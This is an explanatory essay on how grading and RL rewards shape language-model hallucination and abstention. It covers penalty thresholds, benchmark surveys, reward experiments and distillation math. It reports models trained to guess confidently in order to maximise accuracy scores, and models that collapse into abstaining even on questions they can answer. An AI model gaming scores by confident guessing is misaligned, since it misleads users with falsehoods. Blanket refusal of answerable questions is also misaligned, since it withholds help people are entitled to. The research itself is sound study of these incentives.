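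### Why a test-taker should never abstain

The argument about post-training needs only a few lines. Suppose a test uses accuracy-only grading and the question has at least one correct answer.

1. "I don't know" always scores 0.
2. Whatever the test-taker believes, at least one answer must have some probability p above zero of being correct.
3. That answer scores 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p points on average.
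4. Since p is above zero, giving that answer is better than abstaining.

This holds however small p is, and it also applies to a model that can search the web whenever its search fails. It doesn't hold if no correct answer exists, as with the invented microbes in the phenotype study. There, a guess and an abstention both score 0, so accuracy-only grading favors neither.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect on rankings by comparing two models with the same knowledge. When unsure, one abstains and the other guesses. If both can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and one guess in ten is right, the cautious model scores 60 with no errors, and the guesser scores 64 with 36 errors.

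In the example of the minor poets, the model gives four towns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Accuracy-only grading favours naming town A, the most probable, every time. The model would then be right 40% of the time, compared with 30% for the imitator. Accuracy-only grading would remove some of the imitator's errors, but would never lead the model to abstain.

### A penalty that matches a threshold

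The remedy is to take points away for errors. If a wrong answer costs k points and an abstention scores 0, answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average. This is above zero when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make a chosen threshold t the point at which answering starts to pay, set t = k/(1 + k) and solve for the penalty:

k = t/(1 − t)

The table shows the penalty for several thresholds and the average score for answering with two levels of confidence.

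| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Answering at 40% confidence | Answering at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The 40% column applies to town A in the poets example, where "I don't know" has a higher expected score than a guess under all three penalties. The preprint misprints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.

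Giving credit for abstaining works equally well. Adding 3 to every score in the 0.75 row and dividing by 4 produces the earlier rule, which gives an abstention three quarters of a point.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea; India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams use them or have done so, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. The newsletter essay *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, from The Algorithmic Bridge, identifies two additions as the preprint's main contribution. First, Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state the threshold and the penalty, which makes the rubric open. Second, they want this scoring added to benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as the software test SWE-bench, rather than confined to separate tests of hallucination.

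Stating the threshold matters because the best policy depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. A model that is 60% sure of an answer should give it if the penalty is 1 and abstain if the penalty is 3. If the rubric is hidden, a developer has to guess the penalty, and a model tuned for one penalty will do worse under the other. An open rubric lets the same model answer in the first case and abstain in the second.

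Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration. Researchers can test it by asking the same questions with different thresholds and checking whether the model's errors fall as the threshold rises. The model doesn't have to report a probability. Requiring one would lead to odd replies, such as saying that it is 1/365 certain of a birthday.

The OpenAI researchers concede that the penalty for an error should ideally reflect the harm it does to a particular user in a particular task. A medical question might call for a confidence threshold of 0.9 and a pub quiz for 0. They think even a somewhat arbitrary threshold is fair as long as the test states it.

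### How benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine use binary grading: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Judging by its rubric, "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair reply containing a hallucination.

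Four of the ten benchmarks, including WildBench, use language models as graders, and these graders can mark a confident wrong answer as correct. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that they also tend to favour longer replies, even when those replies contain errors. It also reports that binary grading dominates, but it names nine of the same ten benchmarks, so it provides little independent confirmation.

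The survey is good evidence about scoring rules but covers only a small part of what developers measure. It also combines tests of different skills. IFEval checks whether a reply follows instructions, such as using a required format, so full credit for "I don't know" would make little sense there. The case for changing the score is clearest for tests of knowledge and for problems where a wrong answer could mislead someone.

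### Two OpenAI models on one test

In their web summary, Kalai and colleagues show the effect of the scoring rule with SimpleQA results from the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's report on the model's capabilities and risks. SimpleQA is a test of short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Correct, as a share of answers given | 46% | 24% |
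| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |

The older model, o4-mini, is more accurate by two percentage points but makes almost three times as many errors. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error would reverse the ranking. With a penalty of 1 point, both models score below zero, so a model that declined every question would beat them.

The comparison shows that accuracy scores can fail to reveal a large difference in hallucination. It doesn't show that accuracy-only grading made o4-mini guess, because the two models differ in many other ways. The release of gpt-5-thinking-mini also shows that a developer can resist the incentive. The model scored lower on accuracy than its predecessor, so accuracy on this test can't have been OpenAI's only criterion for releasing it.

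### The experiment in Nature

The Nature article adds an experiment with four frontier models. The researchers asked each model all 4,326 SimpleQA questions under several instructions about abstaining, according to the notes accompanying the article's code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*. Asking the same questions each time separates the effect of the instructions from differences in what the models know.

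The scoring rule also determines whether a method for reducing hallucination looks like a defect or an improvement. A consistency check, for example, makes a model withhold answers that it doesn't give consistently. Under accuracy-only grading, the check can't raise the score, and it lowers the score whenever it withholds a correct answer. If the grading penalizes errors, the check can raise the score.

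Suppose a model gives 10 fewer correct answers per 100 questions because of the check. With a penalty of 1 per error, the check would have to prevent more than 10 errors per 100 questions to be worthwhile, while with a penalty of 9, preventing two would be enough.

A developer who invented such a check and judged it by accuracy would therefore discard it. But this reasoning doesn't show how often developers have rejected such methods, or how much less today's models would hallucinate if developers had kept them. The Nature experiment can't show either of these things, because it changed the models' instructions, not their training.

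### How strong is the pressure to guess?

Vempala described the 2025 work as "entirely theoretical". The proof identifies the best strategy for a test-taker that knows the grading is binary and tries to maximize its score. A trained model may do something else, and the proof doesn't show how far any particular training process moves it towards that strategy. According to the web summary, evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage guessing. The preprint's abstract makes the stronger claim that models hallucinate because training and evaluation reward guessing.

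Kang and colleagues had already shown that using accuracy-only grading as the reward in RL can teach a model to guess. The effect of such grading on which model a developer chooses is harder to measure, but we can calculate when it should matter.

Suppose two candidate models each know the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and only one guesses on the rest. If the questions have four options, random guessing adds 15 correct answers on average, so the guesser will almost certainly score higher. On questions about birthdays, it adds an average of only 0.16, less than the model would gain by knowing one more birthday. Accuracy-only grading therefore only weakly favors guessing on birthdays, the preprint's main example, unless the model can narrow down the answer.

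Guessing on SimpleQA is closer to guessing a birthday. If the two OpenAI models had learned equally many of the answers, answering 51 more questions per 100 gave o4-mini only two more correct answers, a success rate of about 4%. Two points can still decide which of two closely matched models ranks higher, but a model that had learned more of the answers could easily make up that difference.

Three of the ten surveyed benchmarks, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, consist entirely of multiple-choice questions, where guessing raises the expected score much more than it does on open questions. If accuracy-only grading causes models to invent birthdays, it may be because a habit of guessing that raises scores on multiple-choice tests carries over to open questions. That is an empirical question that the proof does not settle, just as Goldberg's argument about SFT did not settle whether models generalize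 from unknown examples.

### Criticisms and replies

The Algorithmic Bridge objects that a model can't abstain when it has no sign that it is wrong. Its example is a riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "he is my son". The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. If the riddle is changed so that the mother dies, the surgeon can be the father, but models that know the original may still answer that the surgeon is another mother. A model that is 95% sure of that answer will give it even when the confidence threshold for answering is 90%.

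Kalai and colleagues list unfamiliar kinds of question among the causes of error, and they argue in their web summary that knowing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answer. A small model that knows no Māori can decline every question in the language, while a model that knows a little has to judge how reliable each answer is. This is a good reply for subjects a model knows nothing about, but it doesn't help with the riddle. Penalties can teach a model to abstain when its confidence is low, and perhaps to estimate its confidence better, but they can't make it abstain from an error it can't detect.

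Another doubt raised in the essay is whether companies competing for customers will adopt a scoring rule that exposes flaws in their products. Kalai and colleagues anticipate this difficulty and call the problem "socio-technical", since someone has to persuade the people who run influential leaderboards. They add that separate hallucination tests have attracted little attention, which explains why they want to change existing benchmarks but gives no company a reason to be the first to adopt the new scoring.

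A reader commenting under the essay accuses OpenAI of blaming the tests instead of the technology. The first half of the preprint does blame the technology, since it traces the errors to pretraining. The criticism has some merit against the second half, because OpenAI chooses its own training rewards and which models to release, and errors fell from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini before any general change in benchmarks.

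People also disagree about what hallucinations are, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025). The preprint counts any response with at least one falsehood as an error, so a biography with one wrong date is as bad as an entirely invented one. Kalai and colleagues accept that degrees of error would be more natural for long answers. Their three outcomes also leave out replies that hedge or ask a question, and can't represent errors that depend on something the user didn't say, such as which kind of phone a question was about. Kalai and colleagues defend the three outcomes as an improvement on two.

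### Tests that now count errors

Some evaluations have partly moved away from accuracy-only grading. The GPT-5 system card gives separate figures for correct answers, errors and abstentions on SimpleQA, so readers can apply their own penalties. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (September 2026) reports coverage, the share of questions a model answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. It doesn't treat lower coverage as a failure unless the risk is also known. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini had 48% coverage and 54% risk, while o4-mini had 99% coverage and 76% risk.

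Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, penalizes errors in the main score for AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. A correct answer adds a point, an error subtracts one and an abstention counts as zero, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5.

The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, reached 57% accuracy on the test, the highest of any model up to then. Its hallucination rate was nearly nine in ten, meaning that when it didn't get a question right, it nearly always gave a wrong answer rather than abstaining. Out of 100 questions, it gave 57 correct answers and roughly 38 wrong ones, and abstained on about 5. Its net score, correct answers minus wrong ones, would be about 19. A model with only 30 correct answers but 5 errors and 65 abstentions would score 25.

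Live in the Future uses the Nature article to explain why GPT-5.5's result was "structurally inevitable", but the article supports a weaker conclusion. A high hallucination rate would be unsurprising if OpenAI had selected GPT-5.5 for accuracy alone. The test results don't show how OpenAI trained or selected the model.

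## Changing the reward: training that gives credit for abstaining

To test whether accuracy-only grading makes models guess, researchers can train copies of one model with different rewards and compare how often the copies abstain. Kang and colleagues did this in 2024 with Llama 2 7B, after SFT had taught it to abstain some of the time. Since 2025, several groups have run similar tests on finished assistants, most of which already abstain on some questions.

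### How a right-or-wrong reward removes abstention

Most of these teams used an RL algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each training question, the model writes a group of responses, often eight, and a grader scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and usually divides the difference by the spread of the scores. Training then makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

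In a group with two correct answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, the average score under accuracy-only grading is 0.25. Before the division, each correct answer gets +0.75 and every other response gets −0.25, so the abstentions become less likely. If the group contains no correct answer, all eight responses score 0 and the model learns nothing from it, so accuracy-only grading never makes abstentions more likely.

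Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive the average effect of one group on a choice between two kinds of response, for a version of GRPO without the division. Applied to answering and abstaining, their formula is

push towards answering = (n − 1) × a(1 − a) × (average reward for answering − reward for abstaining)

Here n is the number of responses in the group and a is the probability that the model answers. Under accuracy-only grading, the last bracket is p, the probability that an answer is right, so the push is never towards abstaining. If a wrong answer loses a point, the bracket becomes 2p − 1. For a model that answers 80% of the time and gets 10% of its answers right, a group of eight gives a push of +0.11 under accuracy-only grading and −0.90 with the penalty.

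The factor a(1 − a) shrinks to zero as the model approaches always answering. Once a model has stopped abstaining, further training therefore has almost no effect on how often it abstains, even if the reward later changes.

Accuracy-only grading doesn't push a model towards either answering or abstaining on a question it has no chance of getting right. But the model can still come to abstain less on such questions, because training on other questions changes the same parameters. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that standard RL could cut a model's refusals of unanswerable maths problems by more than 80%. Making such problems 10% of the training data restored much of the lost behaviour, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

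### The same models under two rewards

Two studies compared accuracy-only grading with a three-level reward: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. This reward corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained and tested models on CRAG, a set of factual questions. *KARL* (Cheng Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used Natural Questions (NQ), a set of questions people typed into Google. Both studies also fine-tuned the same models on the correct answers (SFT). The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without retrieved documents, in percent.

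| Training | CRAG: correct | CRAG: wrong | CRAG: abstained | NQ: correct | NQ: wrong | NQ: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 30.6 | 48.1 | 21.3 | 23.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.3 | 75.7 | 0 | 30.1 | 69.9 | 0 |
| RL, accuracy-only | 35.3 | 64.5 | 0.2 | 37.0 | 63.0 | 0 |
| RL, three-level reward | 24.9 | 8.7 | 66.4 | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 |

The two RL rows in each study differ only in the reward, which is strong evidence that the reward controls abstention. The starting model already abstained on some questions. Training with accuracy-only grading removed this behavior, while training with a penalty for errors strengthened it.

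Removing abstention doesn't always increase errors. On NQ, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on only 6% of questions before training. Accuracy-only RL raised its correct answers from 38.7% to 56.3%, so its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7% even though it stopped abstaining. Qwen had abstained far more often before training, and most of its lost abstentions became errors.

SFT also removed abstention completely, without any reward, as the imitation account predicts when the targets never include "I don't know". In all four comparisons (two models in two studies), SFT left more wrong answers than accuracy-only RL. But the comparison doesn't isolate the harm from unknown facts, because neither group separated known from unknown examples in these SFT runs. Wei and colleagues' SFT model also fell from 83% to 16% on grade-school maths, possibly because training on bare answers stopped it from working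 through problems step by step.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the loss of abstention is reversible. They trained Llama 3.1 8B first with accuracy-only grading and then with a reward that favoured abstaining on questions the model couldn't answer. By the second stage, the model no longer produced any abstentions for the new reward to score, so it never learned to abstain again. It ended with 55.5% correct answers and 44.5% wrong ones. When only half the first-stage data used accuracy-only grading, the model abstained on 40.6% of questions at the end of the second stage.

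### Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a reward they call Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR), which compares a response with documents retrieved from the web. The response scores 0 if any part of it contradicts the documents and 1 otherwise. This differs from what Kalai and colleagues call binary grading because, for short questions, a correct answer and "I don't know" both score 1, and only a wrong answer scores 0.

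They applied it to Qwen3-8B, a finished reasoning model, using prompts from real conversations with chatbots. They tested the model on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. In tests both before and after training, they prompted the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The shares of correct answers, and the abstention rates before training, are calculated from the published error rates and accuracies.

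| | PopQA: before | PopQA: after | GPQA: before | GPQA: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.4% | 18.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% |
| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Abstained | 8.4% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 27.5% |
| Correct, as a share of answers given | 22.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 60.9% |

The model gave about 12% fewer correct answers on PopQA and 9% fewer on GPQA. But when the researchers told it to make its best guess, its accuracy was 20.6% on PopQA and 48.8% on GPQA, slightly higher than before training, so it had not forgotten the facts. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

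A model that only maximized this reward would decline every question on which it had any doubt, because abstaining always scores 1, while an answer with probability p of being right scores p on average. Chen and colleagues attribute the model's continued answering to a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which favours keeping answers that are already correct. They also stopped training if performance on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, which may have limited over-abstention.

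Other training on the same prompts reduced errors much less. SFT on the most accurate of eight of the model's own responses lowered the average error rate on the two tests from 60.6% to 60.2%. RL with a language model rating overall quality lowered it to 58.4%, but raised the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%. Rewarding general quality may therefore slightly increase false claims even without accuracy-only grading.

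### From cure to cause

The success of Binary RAR doesn't show that an earlier reward had taught Qwen3-8B to guess. Schulman proposed rewarding abstention to correct guessing that he blamed on SFT, but the method could work whichever post-training stage had caused the guessing. It could also work if the base model already guessed because most of its training text followed questions with answers.

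The accuracy-only runs are better evidence about causes, because the researchers introduced the suspected cause and abstention disappeared. They show that rewarding only accuracy is enough to produce a model that always answers, and the SFT runs show that copying correct answers is also enough. Neither result shows which of the two, if either, made a particular commercial assistant reluctant to abstain. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the assistant's original training with either the reward or the SFT step changed, or at least measure abstention after each stage.

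The biography tests of OLMo 3 7B are a small example of such measurements. The model hardly ever abstained after SFT and abstained far more often after the later stages, so those stages didn't remove abstention. But the results don't include the base model, so they can't show whether SFT reduced abstention or never taught it.

### How much credit to give

If a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r, answering has an expected score of 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the answer is correct, so it beats abstaining when p is greater than (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of r with Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, this time giving the model retrieved documents. Raising r from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers from 26.9% to 19.4%, while correct answers fell only from 57.7% to 56.6%. Raising it to 0.5 cut wrong answers to 15.8%, but correct answers fell to 50.5%.

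Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied r for two smaller models, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct. They used MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. The cells give the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence threshold | Granite 2B | Qwen 4B |
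|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

At a threshold of 25%, a random guess among four options scores as much on average as abstaining, and neither model abstained. Both models abstained more as the reward for abstaining increased.

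Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy, but the Qwen results don't support this well. With a reward of −0.25, the model gave fewer correct answers and more wrong ones than it had before RL. With a reward of 0.3, it gave about 17 fewer of each per 100 questions, so with a penalty of 1 point per error, its score hardly changed (38.1 before RL and 37.7 after). The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance.

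### Why models stop answering altogether

Granite abstained on every question at the highest reward, including ones it had been able to answer. Gao and colleagues saw Llama 3.1 8B do the same on NQ when they trained it with the three-level reward and small batches. They found that early in training, most of the groups that affected abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining nearly always earned the higher reward.

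Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analysed this kind of collapse mathematically in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*. It can happen only if answering every question would score worse on average than abstaining. Because questions partly share the parameters that control willingness to answer, penalties on hard questions also make the model less willing to answer easy ones. Developers usually rely on a separate penalty, for moving away from the starting model, to prevent such drift. But in the usual form of that penalty, its gradient towards answering contains the same factor a(1 − a) as the reward gradient, so both shrink as answers become rare. In their tests, it took no more than ten training steps for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to stop answering questions it could still solve.

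Their condition fits Jha and colleagues' results well. Without the "I don't know" option, Granite was right on 46.8% of the medical questions and Qwen on 67.5%. Granite mostly or entirely stopped answering in the two runs where its accuracy was below the threshold, but not in the two where it was above. Qwen's accuracy was above the threshold in every run, and Qwen never stopped answering.

Bottman and Oblomkov found a similar threshold for the abstention reward on grade-school maths with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which got 70% of its answers right before RL. The threshold is the reward for a correct answer multiplied by this success rate. When the reward for abstaining was below it, no run ended with the model declining 80% or more of the problems. A model that judged each question separately would keep answering those it was confident about, whatever its average accuracy. These results suggest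 that RL partly changes a model's general willingness to answer.

Che and colleagues also found that GRPO can cancel the effect of the penalty size developers choose. When a group contains one answer and seven abstentions, dividing by the spread of the rewards gives a wrong answer the same negative score whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. The model then trains towards a confidence threshold of 0.5, regardless of the one its developers intended.

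One proposal is to have the model answer every question and report its confidence c. In addition to a reward for being correct, the model earns 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right and 1 − c² if it is wrong. This additional reward is highest on average when c equals the true probability of being right. The developer then withholds answers whose reported confidence is below a chosen threshold, which is easy to change. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) instead penalizes wrong answers during training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each such penalty fixes a single threshold, so a use where errors are more or less serious generally requires retraining or another model.

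### Teaching abstention before RL

Jha and colleagues combined SFT and RL in one pipeline, so their study is the closest available to a test of both explanations together. Before training, only 0.03% of Granite's responses on MATH, a set of open-ended competition problems, contained "I don't know." If that rate held during training, about one in 400 groups of eight responses would have contained an abstention. RL with an abstention reward of −0.25 raised correct answers from 46% to 66%, but the model never abstained.

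Goldberg had expected this difficulty in 2023 and recommended some SFT on abstentions first. Jha and colleagues tried two versions. One replaced a random 30% of the target answers with "I don't know". The other followed R-Tuning and replaced only the answers to questions the base model had got wrong. They then applied RL with a range of abstention rewards. The table shows the Granite runs they chose for their main comparison.

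| Training | MedMCQA: correct / wrong / abstained | MATH: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| RL only | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 66.0 / 34.0 / 0 |
| SFT with random abstentions, then RL | 39.0 / 40.0 / 21.0 | 35.0 / 26.0 / 39.0 |
| SFT with R-Tuning, then RL | 47.0 / 45.0 / 8.0 | 21.3 / 33.7 / 44.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did produce abstentions that RL could reward, but the model also gave far fewer correct answers. On MATH, the version with random abstentions gave 8 fewer wrong answers per 100 than RL alone, and 31 fewer correct ones. It also received a lower reward for abstaining (−0.5, compared with −0.25 for RL alone), so the comparison, if anything, understates how much SFT increased abstention.

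The researchers say that R-Tuning did worse because it made the model abstain about 60% of the time before RL. That could explain the MATH result, but on MedMCQA the R-Tuned model ended up abstaining on only 8% of questions and gave more correct answers than the model trained on random abstentions.

The study does not separate the effects of the two causes. No model had SFT on only correct answers before RL, and no run scored an abstention the same as an error. A full test would train four versions of the same base model, combining SFT with or without unknown facts and RL with or without credit for abstaining.

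*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more careful way to introduce abstention into a full training pipeline. The developers sampled an earlier version of the model 16 times per question at each of six levels of reasoning effort. They took abstentions from questions on which the model mostly abstained and was otherwise wrong, and correct answers from questions on which it was mostly correct and otherwise abstained. For RL, they selected questions whose responses mixed abstentions with wrong or correct answers, since other groups of responses teach the model nothing about when to abstain. These questions made up only about 3% of the RL data. Before RL, the model gave wrong answers at high effort to 41% of the test questions on which it abstained at low effort. RL reduced this to 12%.

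### Is there a signal to use?

Rewards can teach a model to abstain selectively only if something inside the model distinguishes questions it should answer from those it shouldn't. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the difference described earlier, between a model's scores for answering and for abstaining, provides such a signal in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. When they compared an answerable question with an unanswerable one, the difference was larger for the answerable question about 81% of the time.

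They then attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and feed-forward layer and tuned the gates to separate the two kinds of question. About 5% of the components in a typical model clearly influenced the decision. Those that pushed towards answering tended to be in earlier layers, while those that pushed towards abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. A small classifier that read these components made the right choice for 81% of questions, 12 percentage points more than the models' own preferences did.

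So the models had a usable signal that they didn't fully use. But they also wrongly favoured abstaining on about 32% of answerable questions, and answering on about 30% of unanswerable ones. Making the components that favoured abstaining up to three times as strong reduced wrong preferences for answering from 30% to 20%, but raised wrong preferences for abstaining from 32% to 42%. The models were therefore poor at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions, as well as biased towards answering.

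Nguyen and colleagues used questions that had no definite answer or lacked the necessary context, not questions about obscure facts, and they didn't investigate how training had shaped the components. The PopQA results from Chen and colleagues are more informative about obscure facts. If Qwen3-8B had declined questions at random, its accuracy on the rest would have stayed near 22%. It rose to 40%, so the model must have had some information about which of its answers were likely to be wrong.

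## What each explanation predicts for a distilled student

A stronger teacher can make a student hallucinate by passing on answers the student doesn't know or a habit of guessing. According to the imitation account, the unknown answers cause the hallucinations. The grading account explains the habit if accuracy-only grading taught the teacher to guess. A simple calculation gives the number of errors to expect from each.

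### An illustration with 1,000 questions

In a hypothetical example, a teacher knows the answers to 800 of 1,000 questions, and its student knows 500 of those 800. When either model guesses, it is right 5% of the time. The student can tell which answers it knows, but it can't tell which 300 of the other 500 the teacher knows. A developer trains the student by SFT and then tests it on 1,000 new questions with the same mix.

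If the teacher is honest, it answers the 800 questions it knows and writes "I don't know" for the rest. On questions the student doesn't know, 60% of the targets are therefore answers and 40% are abstentions. The student learns to respond in the same proportions, so it guesses on 300 of the new questions and gets 15 right and 285 wrong.

If the teacher always guesses when it hasn't learned the answer, the student is never trained on an abstention. The student then guesses on all 500 questions whose answers it hasn't learned, and gets 25 right and 475 wrong.

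The developer could also relabel the targets to match the student's own knowledge, with "I don't know" for all 500 questions it can't answer. The student then abstains on those questions and makes no errors.

| Training targets | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy-only score | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest teacher | 515 | 285 | 200 | 515 | 230 |
| Guessing teacher | 525 | 475 | 0 | 525 | 50 |
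| Relabelled for the student | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Accuracy-only grading ranks the student that makes up the most answers first and the one that makes up none last. A penalty of 1 point per error reverses this order, as does any penalty above 1/19 of a point, and the relabelled student then ranks first. At exactly 1/19 of a point, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 5%, all three students score 500.

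The honest teacher's student states 285 falsehoods, although the teacher itself states none. On average, the student guesses on 120 of the 200 questions the teacher would have declined, and declines 120 of the 300 the teacher could have answered.

Accuracy-only grading could also lead a developer to choose the guessing teacher over the honest one, because it gets 810 questions right instead of 800, even though its student makes 190 more errors.

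### Separating the two sources of error

Let N be the number of questions, T the number the teacher knows, S the number the student knows and g the chance that a guess is right. If the student knows nothing that the teacher doesn't, then

errors due to the knowledge gap = (T − S) × (1 − g)

errors due to the teacher's guessing = (N − T) × (1 − g)

In the example, the knowledge gap causes 285 errors and the teacher's guessing causes 190, for a total of 475 with the guessing teacher. If the student knew 700 answers instead of 500, the knowledge gap would cause only 95 errors, but the teacher's guessing would still cause 190.

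Varying what the teacher knows gives a clearer test than varying what the student knows, because a student that knows more makes fewer errors under either account. Under the imitation account, a more knowledgeable honest teacher produces a student that hallucinates more. If the student still knows 500 answers but the teacher now knows 900, the student is trained on fewer abstentions, and its errors rise from 285 to 380. If the student instead guesses whenever it is unsure, because accuracy-only grading rewarded guessing, it makes 475 errors however much the teacher knows.

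### OpenAI's bound applied to distillation

The OpenAI theorem on generating and classifying statements also predicts errors from an honest teacher. In the version with prompts, whose training examples Kalai and colleagues compare to distillation data, the bound becomes

error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − max |V| / min |E| − δ

Here max |V| is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, min |E| is the smallest number of plausible errors for any prompt, and δ is again the measure of miscalibration. The student counts as accepting a response if it gives that response a probability above 1/min |E|.

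Suppose the honest teacher's student faces questions that each have 20 equally plausible answers, so a guess is right 5% of the time. Each question has 19 errors and two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know", so the threshold is 1/19, or about 5.3%. When the student doesn't know the answer, it gives "I don't know" a probability of 40% and each answer 3%. Because 3% is below the threshold, the student rejects the right answers to the 300 questions that only the teacher knows. These answers make up 30% of the teacher's responses, and the student makes no other classification mistakes. Valid responses are half of the classification test, so the student's error rate there is half of 30%, or 15%.

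The student is also calibrated in the theorem's sense, because 70% of its own responses and 70% of the teacher's are above the threshold. With δ at zero, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 30% − 2/19, or 19.5%, and the actual rate is 28.5%. The bound is tighter when there are more possible wrong answers. For birthdays, with 365 possible dates, it guarantees at least 29.5%, and the actual rate is 29.9%.

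In the proofs in the Nature supplement, Kalai and colleagues construct a very similar student, a calibrated model that repeats the answers it has seen. On other questions, it abstains at the same rate as the training data and otherwise picks an answer at random. With 20 possible answers and 30% of questions answered by the teacher but unknown to the student, its error rate would also be 28.5%. Unlike the student in the illustration, this model has the correct abstention rate for each question, so it abstains on the right ones but makes just as many errors.

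The guarantee depends on four conditions:

- The teacher makes no errors. A teacher that guesses breaks this condition.
- Later prompts resemble the training prompts. In the Nature article, Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and say that even higher error rates may be expected when it fails. The theorem doesn't prove that, and a student whose users mostly asked about things it knew would make fewer errors.
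- δ is small. Minimizing the SFT loss tends to make it small, but on-policy distillation often minimizes a different loss, so the same argument doesn't apply.
- Each prompt has many more wrong answers than valid responses. With four options and an abstention, there are three errors and two valid responses, and the bound loses 67 percentage points.

The related result about facts that appear only once is less useful here because it assumes that the model learns facts only from the training sample, whereas a student has already learned many in pretraining.

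Relabelled targets can meet all four conditions without causing any errors. The student accepts every target, so its classification error rate is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any errors. This is compatible with the claim by Kalai and colleagues that adding abstentions to the training text wouldn't resolve most hallucinations, since ordinary abstentions, unlike the relabelled targets, aren't matched to what the student knows.

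### Predictions that could tell the accounts apart

The table shows what to expect if each account described the only cause of hallucination after post-training.

| Test | Imitation account | Grading account |
|---|---|---|
| Give the same student a more knowledgeable honest teacher | More errors | No change |
| Replace a guessing teacher with an honest one | Errors from the knowledge gap remain | The student stops copying rewarded guesses |
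| Relabel the targets for each student | Guessing stops | Guessing stops, but accuracy falls, so developers may reject the student |
| Ask the same question repeatedly | Wrong answers vary | The student repeats its best guess |
| Apply accuracy-only RL after either cure | The cure lasts, because RL adds no unknown targets | Guessing returns |

OpenAI's theory as a whole makes a weaker prediction for the honest teacher than the one in the table's last column, because its bound implies that some errors will remain.

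### Varied or repeated wrong answers

In the minor poets example, the imitator names town A 40% of the time, while a model trained to maximize accuracy always names it. If a poet was born in town C, two wrong answers from the imitator would match 41% of the time, while two from the accuracy-trained model would always match.

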